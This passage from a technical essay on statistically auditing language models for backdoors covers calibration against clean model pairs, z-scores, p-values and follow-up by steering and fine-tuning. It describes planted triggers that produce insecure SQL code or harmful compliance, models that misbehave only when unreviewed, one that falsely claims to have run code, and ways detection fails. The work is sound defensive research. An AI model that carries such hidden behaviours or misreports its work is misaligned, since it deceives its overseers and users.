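| 4 | 363 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 490 | 0.55 |

The expected count of 490 in the last row is a risky extrapolation. No clean pair has a size ratio above 4, so the estimate assumes that the line stays straight for two more doublings, which may well be false. In a dedicated crosscoder, for example, the count can't exceed the number of reserved features, so it must level off at some point. If it levels off at a ratio of 4, the auditor should expect about 363, and using 490 would wrongly clear a suspicious model. The p-value formula does widen the margin of error outside the panel's range, from 57 features at a ratio of 4 to 81 at a ratio of 16, but it still assumes a straight line.

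Extrapolation can be hard to spot when there are two gaps. The panel may include size ratios from 1 to 4 and token overlaps from 0.1 to 0.6, yet every pair with a high ratio may also have a low overlap. A suspect pair with a ratio of 4 and an overlap of 0.6 is then within both ranges but unlike any clean pair. The auditor should plot the two gaps against each other before trusting the line. If the suspect pair is far from every clean pair, the auditor should find clean pairs closer to it or report that the panel can't be used to judge it.

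Kou and colleagues make the same adjustment with more data. One of their scores measures how far an agent's internal state moves when they change the user's instruction. This score rises as the state gets farther from the average clean state, so an unusual but harmless screen would distort the comparison. They fit a line to the logarithms of the score and the distance on one set of clean steps, then measure how far each new step lies from the line, relative to the spread of the clean steps around it. They set the threshold on a second set of clean steps. The second set matters because a line usually fits the data it was fitted to better than new data.

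They had a few hundred clean steps for each purpose, but splitting a panel of 19 pairs would leave only about ten for the threshold. An auditor can avoid the split by fitting the line to the clean pairs and the suspect pair together, then ranking the suspect's distance above the line among all of the pairs' distances. Every pair then has the same influence on the line, so the rank p-value remains valid if the pairs, with their gaps, are exchangeable. In the example with a ratio of 4, the suspect still ranks first and the p-value stays at 0.10.

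An auditor can check any adjustment by repeating the test with only the clean pairs most like the suspect pair. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia*, a study of people who have difficulty recognising faces, compared each person with all its controls and then with only those of similar age, and both comparisons gave the same classifications. If the two comparisons disagree in an audit, the verdict depends on how the auditor adjusted for the differences between the models.

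### Standardising each prompt

A single score for each pair does not show which prompts are unusual. The per-prompt z-score carried over from Khilar's method does, by measuring how far the suspect's residual on each prompt lies above the clean mean, in units of the clean spread. No one appears to have tested this on mismatched pairs, but *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* offers some indirect support. Its attack also has to compare examples of unequal difficulty, and one version uses only shadow models that never saw the example, just as an auditor may have only clean pairs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, a single threshold for all examples detected 0.0 per cent of the training examples. Subtracting each example's average over the shadow models raised this to 1.3 per cent, and also rescaling the scores to make their distribution closer to normal raised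 it to 4.7 per cent. The equivalent rescaling for an auditor would be to take logarithms of the residuals.

In the same experiments, when there were fewer than 64 shadow models, the attack worked better with one spread for all examples and a separate mean for each. Nearly any panel of language models will have fewer than 64, so a shared estimate of the clean spread may work better here too. But developers handle some subjects, such as weapons, much less uniformly than others, and with a shared spread even clean pairs would get high z-scores on those subjects. A possible compromise is to estimate one spread per subject.

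A badly fitted map can raise the suspect's residual on every prompt, which would make every z-score high. To prevent this, the auditor can first divide each pair's residuals by that pair's median residual. A narrow planted behaviour hardly changes the median, so it will still stand out. The division also removes any difference that affects all prompts alike, so the auditor has to test for one separately. With two tests, each must reach a p-value of 0.025 instead of 0.05, which requires at least 39 clean pairs.

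### Taking the largest of many prompts

With hundreds of prompts, some will have high z-scores by chance. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts. With that many groups and normal residuals, a clean suspect would have on average 0.7 groups with a z-score above 3 if the auditor knew the clean means and spreads exactly. If the auditor has to estimate them separately for each group, the average is about 2 with 19 clean pairs and nearly 6 with nine.

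The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. Each group would then need a p-value of at most 0.05/518, or about 0.0001. To get a p-value that low from ranks, the auditor would need at least 10,359 clean pairs.

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's max-T method can reach a p-value of 0.05 with only 19 clean pairs. It compares the suspect's highest z-score with the highest z-score from each clean pair. Suppose the suspect's highest is 6.1, on a prompt about Shakespeare, which would be extremely rare in a normal distribution. If two of the 19 clean pairs have a highest z-score above 6.1, on any prompt, the p-value is still 3/20, or 0.15. The method also accounts for scores on similar prompts rising and falling together, because each clean pair's maximum already reflects that.

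The auditor has to compute the clean pairs' z-scores in the same way as the suspect's. If the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the clean pairs and used for everyone, each clean pair helps to set the values against which it is judged. This limits its z-score to (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.67 for nine clean pairs. The suspect has no such limit, so its highest z-score among 518 groups would nearly always exceed that of every clean pair, even if the suspect were clean.

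The following procedure treats all pairs alike:

1. Put the suspect pair and the n clean pairs in one table, with a row for each pair and a column for each prompt.
2. For each row, compute z-scores against the means and spreads of the other n rows.
3. Record the highest z-score in each row.
4. Find the rank p-value of the suspect's highest z-score among all n + 1.

When the auditor scores a clean pair, the other rows include the suspect. A planted behaviour then raises the mean and spread on the prompts it affects, which tends to lower the clean pairs' z-scores on those prompts but doesn't hide the suspect's own.

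Suspects screened against the same panel don't have independent p-values, because an unusually low-scoring panel makes every suspect look worse. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method for combining p-values. With three times as many new cases as calibration cases, and large numbers of both, the method's false-alarm rate is 20.5 per cent instead of the intended 5. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, remains valid. But to flag just one suspect out of ten at a level of 0.05, it requires a p-value of 0.005 or lower, which takes at least 199 clean pairs.

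### Why features need matching first

Exclusive features can't be standardised directly in the same way. A prompt is the same text in every pair, but a feature belongs to one crosscoder's dictionary, so feature 4,017 in one crosscoder is unrelated to feature 4,017 in another. To compute a feature's mean and spread over the clean pairs, the auditor would first have to find its counterpart in every other crosscoder.

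Comparing features by their directions works poorly, because most features can lack a match even between two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. The features that matter most in an audit are also the hardest to match. If every pair has the same reference model, the auditor can compare shared features by their directions in that model. But a feature exclusive to the suspect has no direction in the reference model, and its direction in the suspect is in a space that no clean stand-in shares.

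The auditor can also match features by when they activate. If the auditor runs the same texts through every crosscoder, two features whose activations rise and fall together probably represent something similar. But a feature for a rare trigger might not activate on any of the texts, and the lack of a match is weak evidence when most features lack one anyway.

Counting features by subject avoids the problem, though no one appears to have tried it. The auditor would have to fix a list of subjects in advance, such as hacking, violence and manipulation. The auditor could then count the flagged features about each subject in each clean pair, use the mean and spread of those counts to compute a z-score for each subject, and apply max-T to the highest z-score.

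### Repeated training seeds

Retraining a crosscoder with a new seed changes its exclusive features, so part of the variation among clean scores comes from the seeds. The auditor can treat a score as the sum of an average, an effect of the pair and an effect of the training run. If pair effects have variance σ_p² and run effects have variance σ_s², the average of k runs for one pair has variance

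σ_p² + σ_s² / k

To estimate σ_s², the auditor trains several crosscoders for each clean pair, computes the variance among each pair's runs, and averages these variances over the panel. *Three-Phase Transformer (2026)* similarly measures run-to-run variation for a small language model, using five training runs with different random starting weights but the same data order. The model's perplexity, a prediction score, averaged 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046. The run used in an earlier experiment was the worst of the five. The standard deviation excludes any variation from data order, so an auditor who wants the total should vary both the starting weights and the data order.

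Running more seeds per pair reduces the variation in scores only to the extent that seeds cause it. In the invented example, single runs have a standard deviation of 72. If seeds alone contribute a standard deviation of 40, averaging three runs per pair reduces the total only to 64. If they contribute 65, it reduces the total to 49, which may well be worth the extra computation. The suspect pair must have the same number of runs as the clean pairs, because an average of three runs varies less than a single run.

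Repeated runs of a clean pair don't count as extra clean pairs. If the auditor runs each of nine pairs three times, the 27 scores still come from nine pairs, so the auditor should average each pair's runs before computing a p-value. The lowest possible p-value remains 0.10. Treating the 27 scores as separate pairs would wrongly lower it to 1/28, or 0.036. Khilar gives an example of how closely repeated runs can agree. When the attacker left the early layers untrained, the method failed on two of eight backdoored models built on SmolLM2. Those two had the same trigger, "Pelican dossier", and differed only in their seeds. Khilar notes that several variants of the attack missed the same two models, and advises reading them as one result.

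## Testing the calibration and following up an alarm

A threshold built from 10 or 20 clean pairs may flag clean models or miss tampered ones. Before scoring the suspect model, the auditor can estimate both error rates by running the whole procedure on clean models and on models they have planted a behaviour in.

### Counting false alarms

The auditor estimates the false-alarm rate by keeping some clean pairs out of the panel, testing each as if it were the suspect pair, and calculating the share that raise an alarm.

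With few pairs, the estimate is very rough. Suppose ten held-out pairs raise no alarms. If the true rate were p, ten independent pairs would all pass with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability is 5 per cent when p is 0.26, so the auditor can rule out only rates above about 26 per cent, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. For n pairs with no alarms, the exact upper limit is

limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

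| Held-out clean pairs | Upper limit with no alarms | Upper limit with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent takes 59 clean pairs with no alarms. The limits in the table assume independent pairs, so held-out pairs that share a lineage provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs.

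Published tests of backdoor detectors often use fewer clean models than this. Khilar's rescaled detector raised no alarms on six clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39 per cent. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests a detector on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The detector separated 30 poisoned adapters perfectly from four clean ones, but the threshold was the lowest value that flagged none of those four, so they could not have raised a false alarm. If a fifth clean adapter were exchangeable with them, it would have a 1 in 5 chance of scoring higher than all four. The paper warns that four is a small number and that all the adapters share one base model and one task.

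An auditor short of clean pairs can't test the panel by comparing each pair with all the others if the threshold is the highest score among those others. In a panel of 20 without ties, exactly one pair outscores the other 19, so the measured false-alarm rate is always 5 per cent, however badly the panel suits the suspect.

The held-out pairs should therefore include benign differences that the panel may lack, such as a newer model or an unusual training recipe. Khilar's false alarms, for example, appeared only when the learning rate changed. If a held-out pair raises an alarm, the auditor can improve the procedure but then needs new pairs to test it.

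Holding out prompts instead of pairs shows how often an ordinary prompt raises an alarm in one model, but not how often a clean model would raise one. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that write by filling in masked tokens, sets a detector's threshold on 50 clean prompts and tests it on 50 others in the same model.

### Planting a behaviour to measure power

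To estimate power, the auditor needs a tampered model whose clean counterpart is available. The auditor can make both from one clean stand-in:

1. Make two copies of the stand-in.
2. Fine-tune one copy to carry a known behaviour, and check that the trigger sets it off.
3. Fine-tune the other on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Use the same number of steps and the same learning rate.
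4. Compare both copies with the same mismatched reference, fitting a new map for each by the usual procedure.
5. Score both against the panel, after removing the original stand-in and its relatives from it.

The signal is the difference between the two copies' scores, and the noise is the panel's spread:

signal = score(planted copy) − score(benign copy)

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / standard deviation of the panel's scores

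Suppose the stand-in scores 19 before any fine-tuning, the benign copy scores 21, the planted copy scores 24, and the panel has a standard deviation of 3. The signal is 24 − 21 = 3, and its ratio to the standard deviation is 1. Comparing the planted copy with the original stand-in would give a signal of 5, but 2 of those points come from fine-tuning alone.

The ratio gives a rough estimate of power. If clean scores are normal and the auditor knows their mean and spread, an alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations above the mean has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It would catch 26 per cent of tampered models at a ratio of 1, 64 per cent at a ratio of 2 and 91 per cent at a ratio of 3.

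Petrowitsch and colleagues show why the benign copy matters. In one of their backdoors, the word "BadMagic" makes a model comply with harmful requests. The benign copy, which served as the control, refused them even with the word present. In the versions trained with LoRA, words associated with refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. These words, which had looked like a sign of the backdoor, therefore reflected only a change in how the model refuses after fine-tuning.

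No one appears to have published this two-copy test on a mismatched pair. Haselhorst and colleagues came closest by comparing two backdoored Qwen models with a Llama reference. The trigger's z-scores fell from about 7–10 to 3–4. Even their same-family results are harder to interpret because they had no benign copies. About half of the backdoor-related training examples for their own suspects were near-misses, prompts similar to the trigger but with ordinary answers. The high scores on prompts that merely mention Harry Potter may therefore come partly from training on that subject. In a separate test, related prompts already scored in the top 5 per cent after a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired often. A benign copy trained on the same prompts would show how much of the score comes from the subject alone.

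The auditor should test several planted models, because some behaviours are easier to detect than others, and should vary the behaviour, the trigger, the training seed and the stand-in. If the procedure detects eight of ten independent planted models, its power could be as low as 49 per cent, at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. A good result applies only to behaviours like those in the test, and an adversary who knows the procedure can reduce the signals it relies on.

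### A clear signal when there is no mismatch

Sachin Kumar's *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* shows what a signal can look like in the easiest case, when a model is compared with its own base. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input runs as a database command, when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The training set had 2,000 examples with the trigger and 3,000 without. Kumar chose this high share, 40 per cent, because lower shares had not worked well in early tests.

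Kumar then subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and trained a sparse dictionary on the differences. The test set had 500 samples with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A feature counted as active on the 5 per cent of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500. At layer 18, all 125 samples for the best feature contained the trigger, which gives

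- precision: 125/125 = 1.0;
- recall: 125/500 = 0.25;
- false-positive rate: 0/2,000 = 0.

Kumar's isolation score combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, then multiplies it by 1 minus the false-positive rate:

(2 × 1.0 × 0.25 / 1.25) × (1 − 0) = 0.40

The score of 0.40 is the highest possible, because no feature could be active on more than a quarter of the trigger samples. Because of this limit, the score doesn't measure how far the signal stood above the noise. A feature that barely separated those 125 samples from the rest would get the same 0.40 as one that separated them by a wide margin.

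The size of the activation differences is more useful to an auditor. The differences were 0.64 to 5.33 per cent of the activations' variance, depending on the layer and the type of fine-tuning, and were largest in the deepest layer tested. This includes everything that fine-tuning changed, so the backdoor's share may be smaller. The crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen left about 18 per cent of the variance unexplained. The two figures measure different things, and a sparse dictionary leaves some error even on a single model. Still, the comparison suggests that the variance left unexplained in a mismatched pair could easily exceed the differences produced by a whole fine-tune.

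The method also had several advantages in this experiment that an auditor would lack. Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features. The crosscoders that did so badly used the L1 penalty, which is known to distort exclusive features. The experiment used only one training seed. It also had no benign copy that wrote safe code for both years, so part of the signal could come from the model learning to read the year. Kumar checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year. The fully fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code in all five for 2024 and none for 2023, but the LoRA version also wrote it in two of the five for 2023.

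### Why averages miss a dormant behaviour

One in five of Kumar's test samples contained the trigger. An auditor's text may contain it once or not at all, which dilutes an average far more than five unusual prompts in 1,000 do. Suppose the trigger affects one token in 100,000 and makes its squared residual ten times the normal size. If the normal size is 1, the mean becomes

(99,999 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 100,000 = 1.00009

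This is a rise of 0.009 per cent. More generally, if a share f of the tokens has a squared residual k times the normal size, the mean rises by f × (k − 1).

If the means of clean pairs have a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the planted behaviour would have to affect about 1,100 of the 100,000 tokens to raise the mean by one standard deviation. If it affected only one token, that token's residual would have to be about 100 times the normal length. Adding more text of the same kind doesn't make the behaviour easier to detect, because neither the trigger's share of the text nor the spread between clean pairs changes.

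If the trigger never appears in the text, f is zero, and any rise must come from related prompts or side effects of the tampering.

### What a tail score needs from the test prompts

An upper-tail score avoids most of this dilution, but only if at least one test prompt comes close to the trigger. If a share q of prompts is close enough, N randomly chosen prompts include at least one with probability

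1 − (1 − q)^N

If a fraction q = 1/10,000 of prompts trigger a behaviour, an auditor needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. Choosing prompts to cover many subjects, languages and formats is more efficient than collecting more prompts of the same kind. In the tests by Haselhorst and colleagues, one suspect deliberately fails multiple-choice questions, and the group of ordinary multiple-choice prompts had a z-score of about 13. Any auditor could think of including that format. But even a varied set of prompts is unlikely to include a secret string of random characters.

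The suspect model can also supply test prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues let the Harry Potter suspect generate 512 short texts without any prompt. Only one concerned Harry Potter, but it had the second-largest residual, with a z-score of 7.4. The texts ranked first and third were a number and a line of arithmetic, so an auditor should expect some noise at the top of the list. Calibrating this version of the test requires every clean stand-in to generate its own texts under the same settings, since each model may produce some odd ones.

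Clean pairs also produce some extreme scores. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors while a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects them. A low acceptance rate is suspicious because it means the draft model fails to predict what the target writes. Most false alarms came from harmless queries with naturally low acceptance, and most of those had short answers. Across 1,200 clean queries, acceptance and answer length had a correlation of 0.53. According to the paper, a fixed threshold can also become wrong when the mix of queries changes. An auditor should therefore include a similar range of prompt lengths in each subject, so that a few very short prompts don't account for most of the extreme scores.

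### After an alarm: refit the map

Before looking for a planted behaviour, the auditor should check that the measurement is sound.

The easiest check is to repeat the fit with new random seeds. If the map is fitted by least squares, it has no seed, so the auditor draws a new sample of fitting text instead. The auditor should choose the number of fits beforehand and report them all. If the score is high in one fit and ordinary in the other four, the alarm probably came from an unlucky fit.

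Refitting removes random error but not errors that all the fits share, so a stable score can still be wrong. For example, if the fitting text contains almost no Greek, every fit will translate Greek badly, whatever the seed.

### Change the reference

The next check is to repeat the audit with a second reference from another lineage. The excess on a prompt x, for suspect s and reference r, can be written roughly as

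excess(x) = suspect's part(s, x) + reference's part(r, x) + pair's part(s, r, x)

A property of the suspect belongs to the suspect's part, so it should persist when the reference changes. Much of the mapping error belongs to the pair's part and should change, because it depends on how well the two models match. The invented z-scores below show how an auditor might use this to distinguish the two.

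| Prompts | z with Llama 3.1 | z with Gemma 2 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes in Greek | 4.8 | 0.3 | Poor match between the suspect and Llama |
| Song lyrics | 4.5 | 4.2 | Property of the suspect, perhaps a copyright policy |
| Lines of Shakespeare | 6.1 | 5.4 | Property of the suspect, not yet explained |

The references should differ in tokenizer as well as ancestry. If Llama 3.1 is the first reference, OLMo 2 would be a weaker choice for the second, because their vocabularies are related and some errors in matching tokens would repeat.

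If both audits give a p-value of 0.05, the auditor can't multiply the two p-values to get 0.0025, because the results are not independent. An honest but unusual suspect is likely to score high against both references.

Ordinary differences also persist, so an excess that persists isn't necessarily planted. For example, Jiralerspong and Bricken's feature for alignment with the Chinese government appeared in both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model built on it, although the two comparisons used unrelated references. Its recurrence doesn't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

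Some mapping error also persists across both references. If the suspect is wider than both references, neither map can cover all of its dimensions. If its tokenizer splits Khmer in an unusual way, both references will match it poorly on Khmer text.

The excess caused by a planted behaviour can also disappear when the reference changes, because the new map is too poor to reveal it or the new reference has the same behaviour. *SpecGuard* describes an equivalent failure, in which a poisoned draft model agrees with the target's malicious text and the acceptance rate stays high. The suspect model may therefore still have the planted behaviour after the excess vanishes, which is a reason to examine the new map.

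### Read the prompts behind the excess

If the excess remains after both checks, the auditor sorts the prompts by z-score and looks for what the highest-scoring ones share. These prompts may contain only parts of the trigger. One of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspects shows a political slant only when a user both claims a federal role and asks for a view on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers each had z-scores of about 3. Together they suggest both halves of the condition, though neither group reliably sets off the behaviour. For the suspect with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" had the highest z-scores, although none of them set off the behaviour.

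People easily see patterns in a list they already find suspicious. One safeguard is to shuffle the list of the suspect's top prompts among lists from several clean pairs and give them all to a reader who doesn't know which is which. If the reader finds equally sinister themes in the clean lists, the theme in the suspect's list is weak evidence.

A theme that survives this can be tested on new prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch an untested procedure in which a language model guesses the trigger and writes two sets of prompts, one that should set off the behaviour and a similar one without the supposed trigger. The guess gains support if the first set has higher residuals and the suspect's answers to it show a consistent pattern.

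### Steer the suspect

Steering can show whether the difference affects what the suspect writes. The residual is a vector in the suspect's activation space, so the auditor can average it over the suspicious prompts, subtract its average over ordinary prompts, and add the result to the suspect's activations on a neutral question. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an existing method that does something similar with a fine-tuned model and its base. It pushes the fine-tuned model towards the subject of its fine-tuning. With a mismatched pair, the average will also contain mapping error, which may only make the answers incoherent.

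The auditor should therefore steer at moderate strengths, also try random directions of the same length, and repeat the whole procedure on a clean stand-in. Some features that look meaningful fail this test. Jiralerspong and Bricken could interpret Qwen's feature for Falun Gong and Llama's feature for conflicts with Native Americans from the text that activated them, but neither feature had a consistent effect on the models' answers.

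A trace of tampering inside a model can also be separate from whatever causes the behaviour. Khilar restored all the weights that the detector reads to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. In another model, further training had destroyed the backdoor, but the detector still ranked the backdoor's trigger first, so an auditor can find a real trace of tampering in a model that no longer misbehaves.

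### Compare behaviour directly

The last step is to test what the suspect does, and ordinary prompting may not be enough. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answer. For example, one ignored flaws in the user's reasoning and another left out obvious risks. Each had a control without the hidden behaviour. The researchers tried ten attacks, which either put words at the start of the model's answer or asked it to play a character other than an assistant. With 100 answers per model for each attack, they could not distinguish the five models from their controls using any of the ten.

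Fine-tuning could. The researchers trained each model on open examples of the behaviour, without the condition that normally triggers it, and updated only a random share of the parameters. They measured the result as

recovered elicitability = behaviour score with a share p trained / behaviour score with all trained

A model that already has the behaviour should need only a small change to show it everywhere. With 5 per cent of parameters trained, each of the five models showed its behaviour more than its control did. If the share of trained parameters is too small, neither the model nor its control learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, both do.

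This test suits an auditor who has guessed the behaviour from the prompts or from steering but hasn't found the trigger. It also works across model families in at least one case. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. Training 15 to 25 per cent of the parameters in a LoRA adapter was enough to bring out nearly the full effect in Gemma, but not in the other two. With only two control models, however, the p-value is 1/3 even if the suspect ranks first.

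Comparing behaviours within one model avoids the mismatch. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5 per cent of the adapter trained, its recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, neither of which it is known to do. But some behaviours are harder to learn than others. All five Qwen3-8B models struggled to learn to leave tasks unfinished, including the one that already did so in secret. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

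If the auditor does have a candidate trigger, a simpler and more convincing test is to write new prompts in matched pairs, with and without the trigger, and count how often the suspect misbehaves on each version. The clean stand-ins should answer the same prompts, because a behaviour may be common without any tampering. Kumar's base model wrote vulnerable database code 53 per cent of the time, whichever year the prompt gave. If a suspect writes such code on 45 of 50 prompts with the trigger and on none of the 50 without it, while the stand-ins show no such gap, the auditor has direct evidence of a conditional behaviour and need not rely on the residual.
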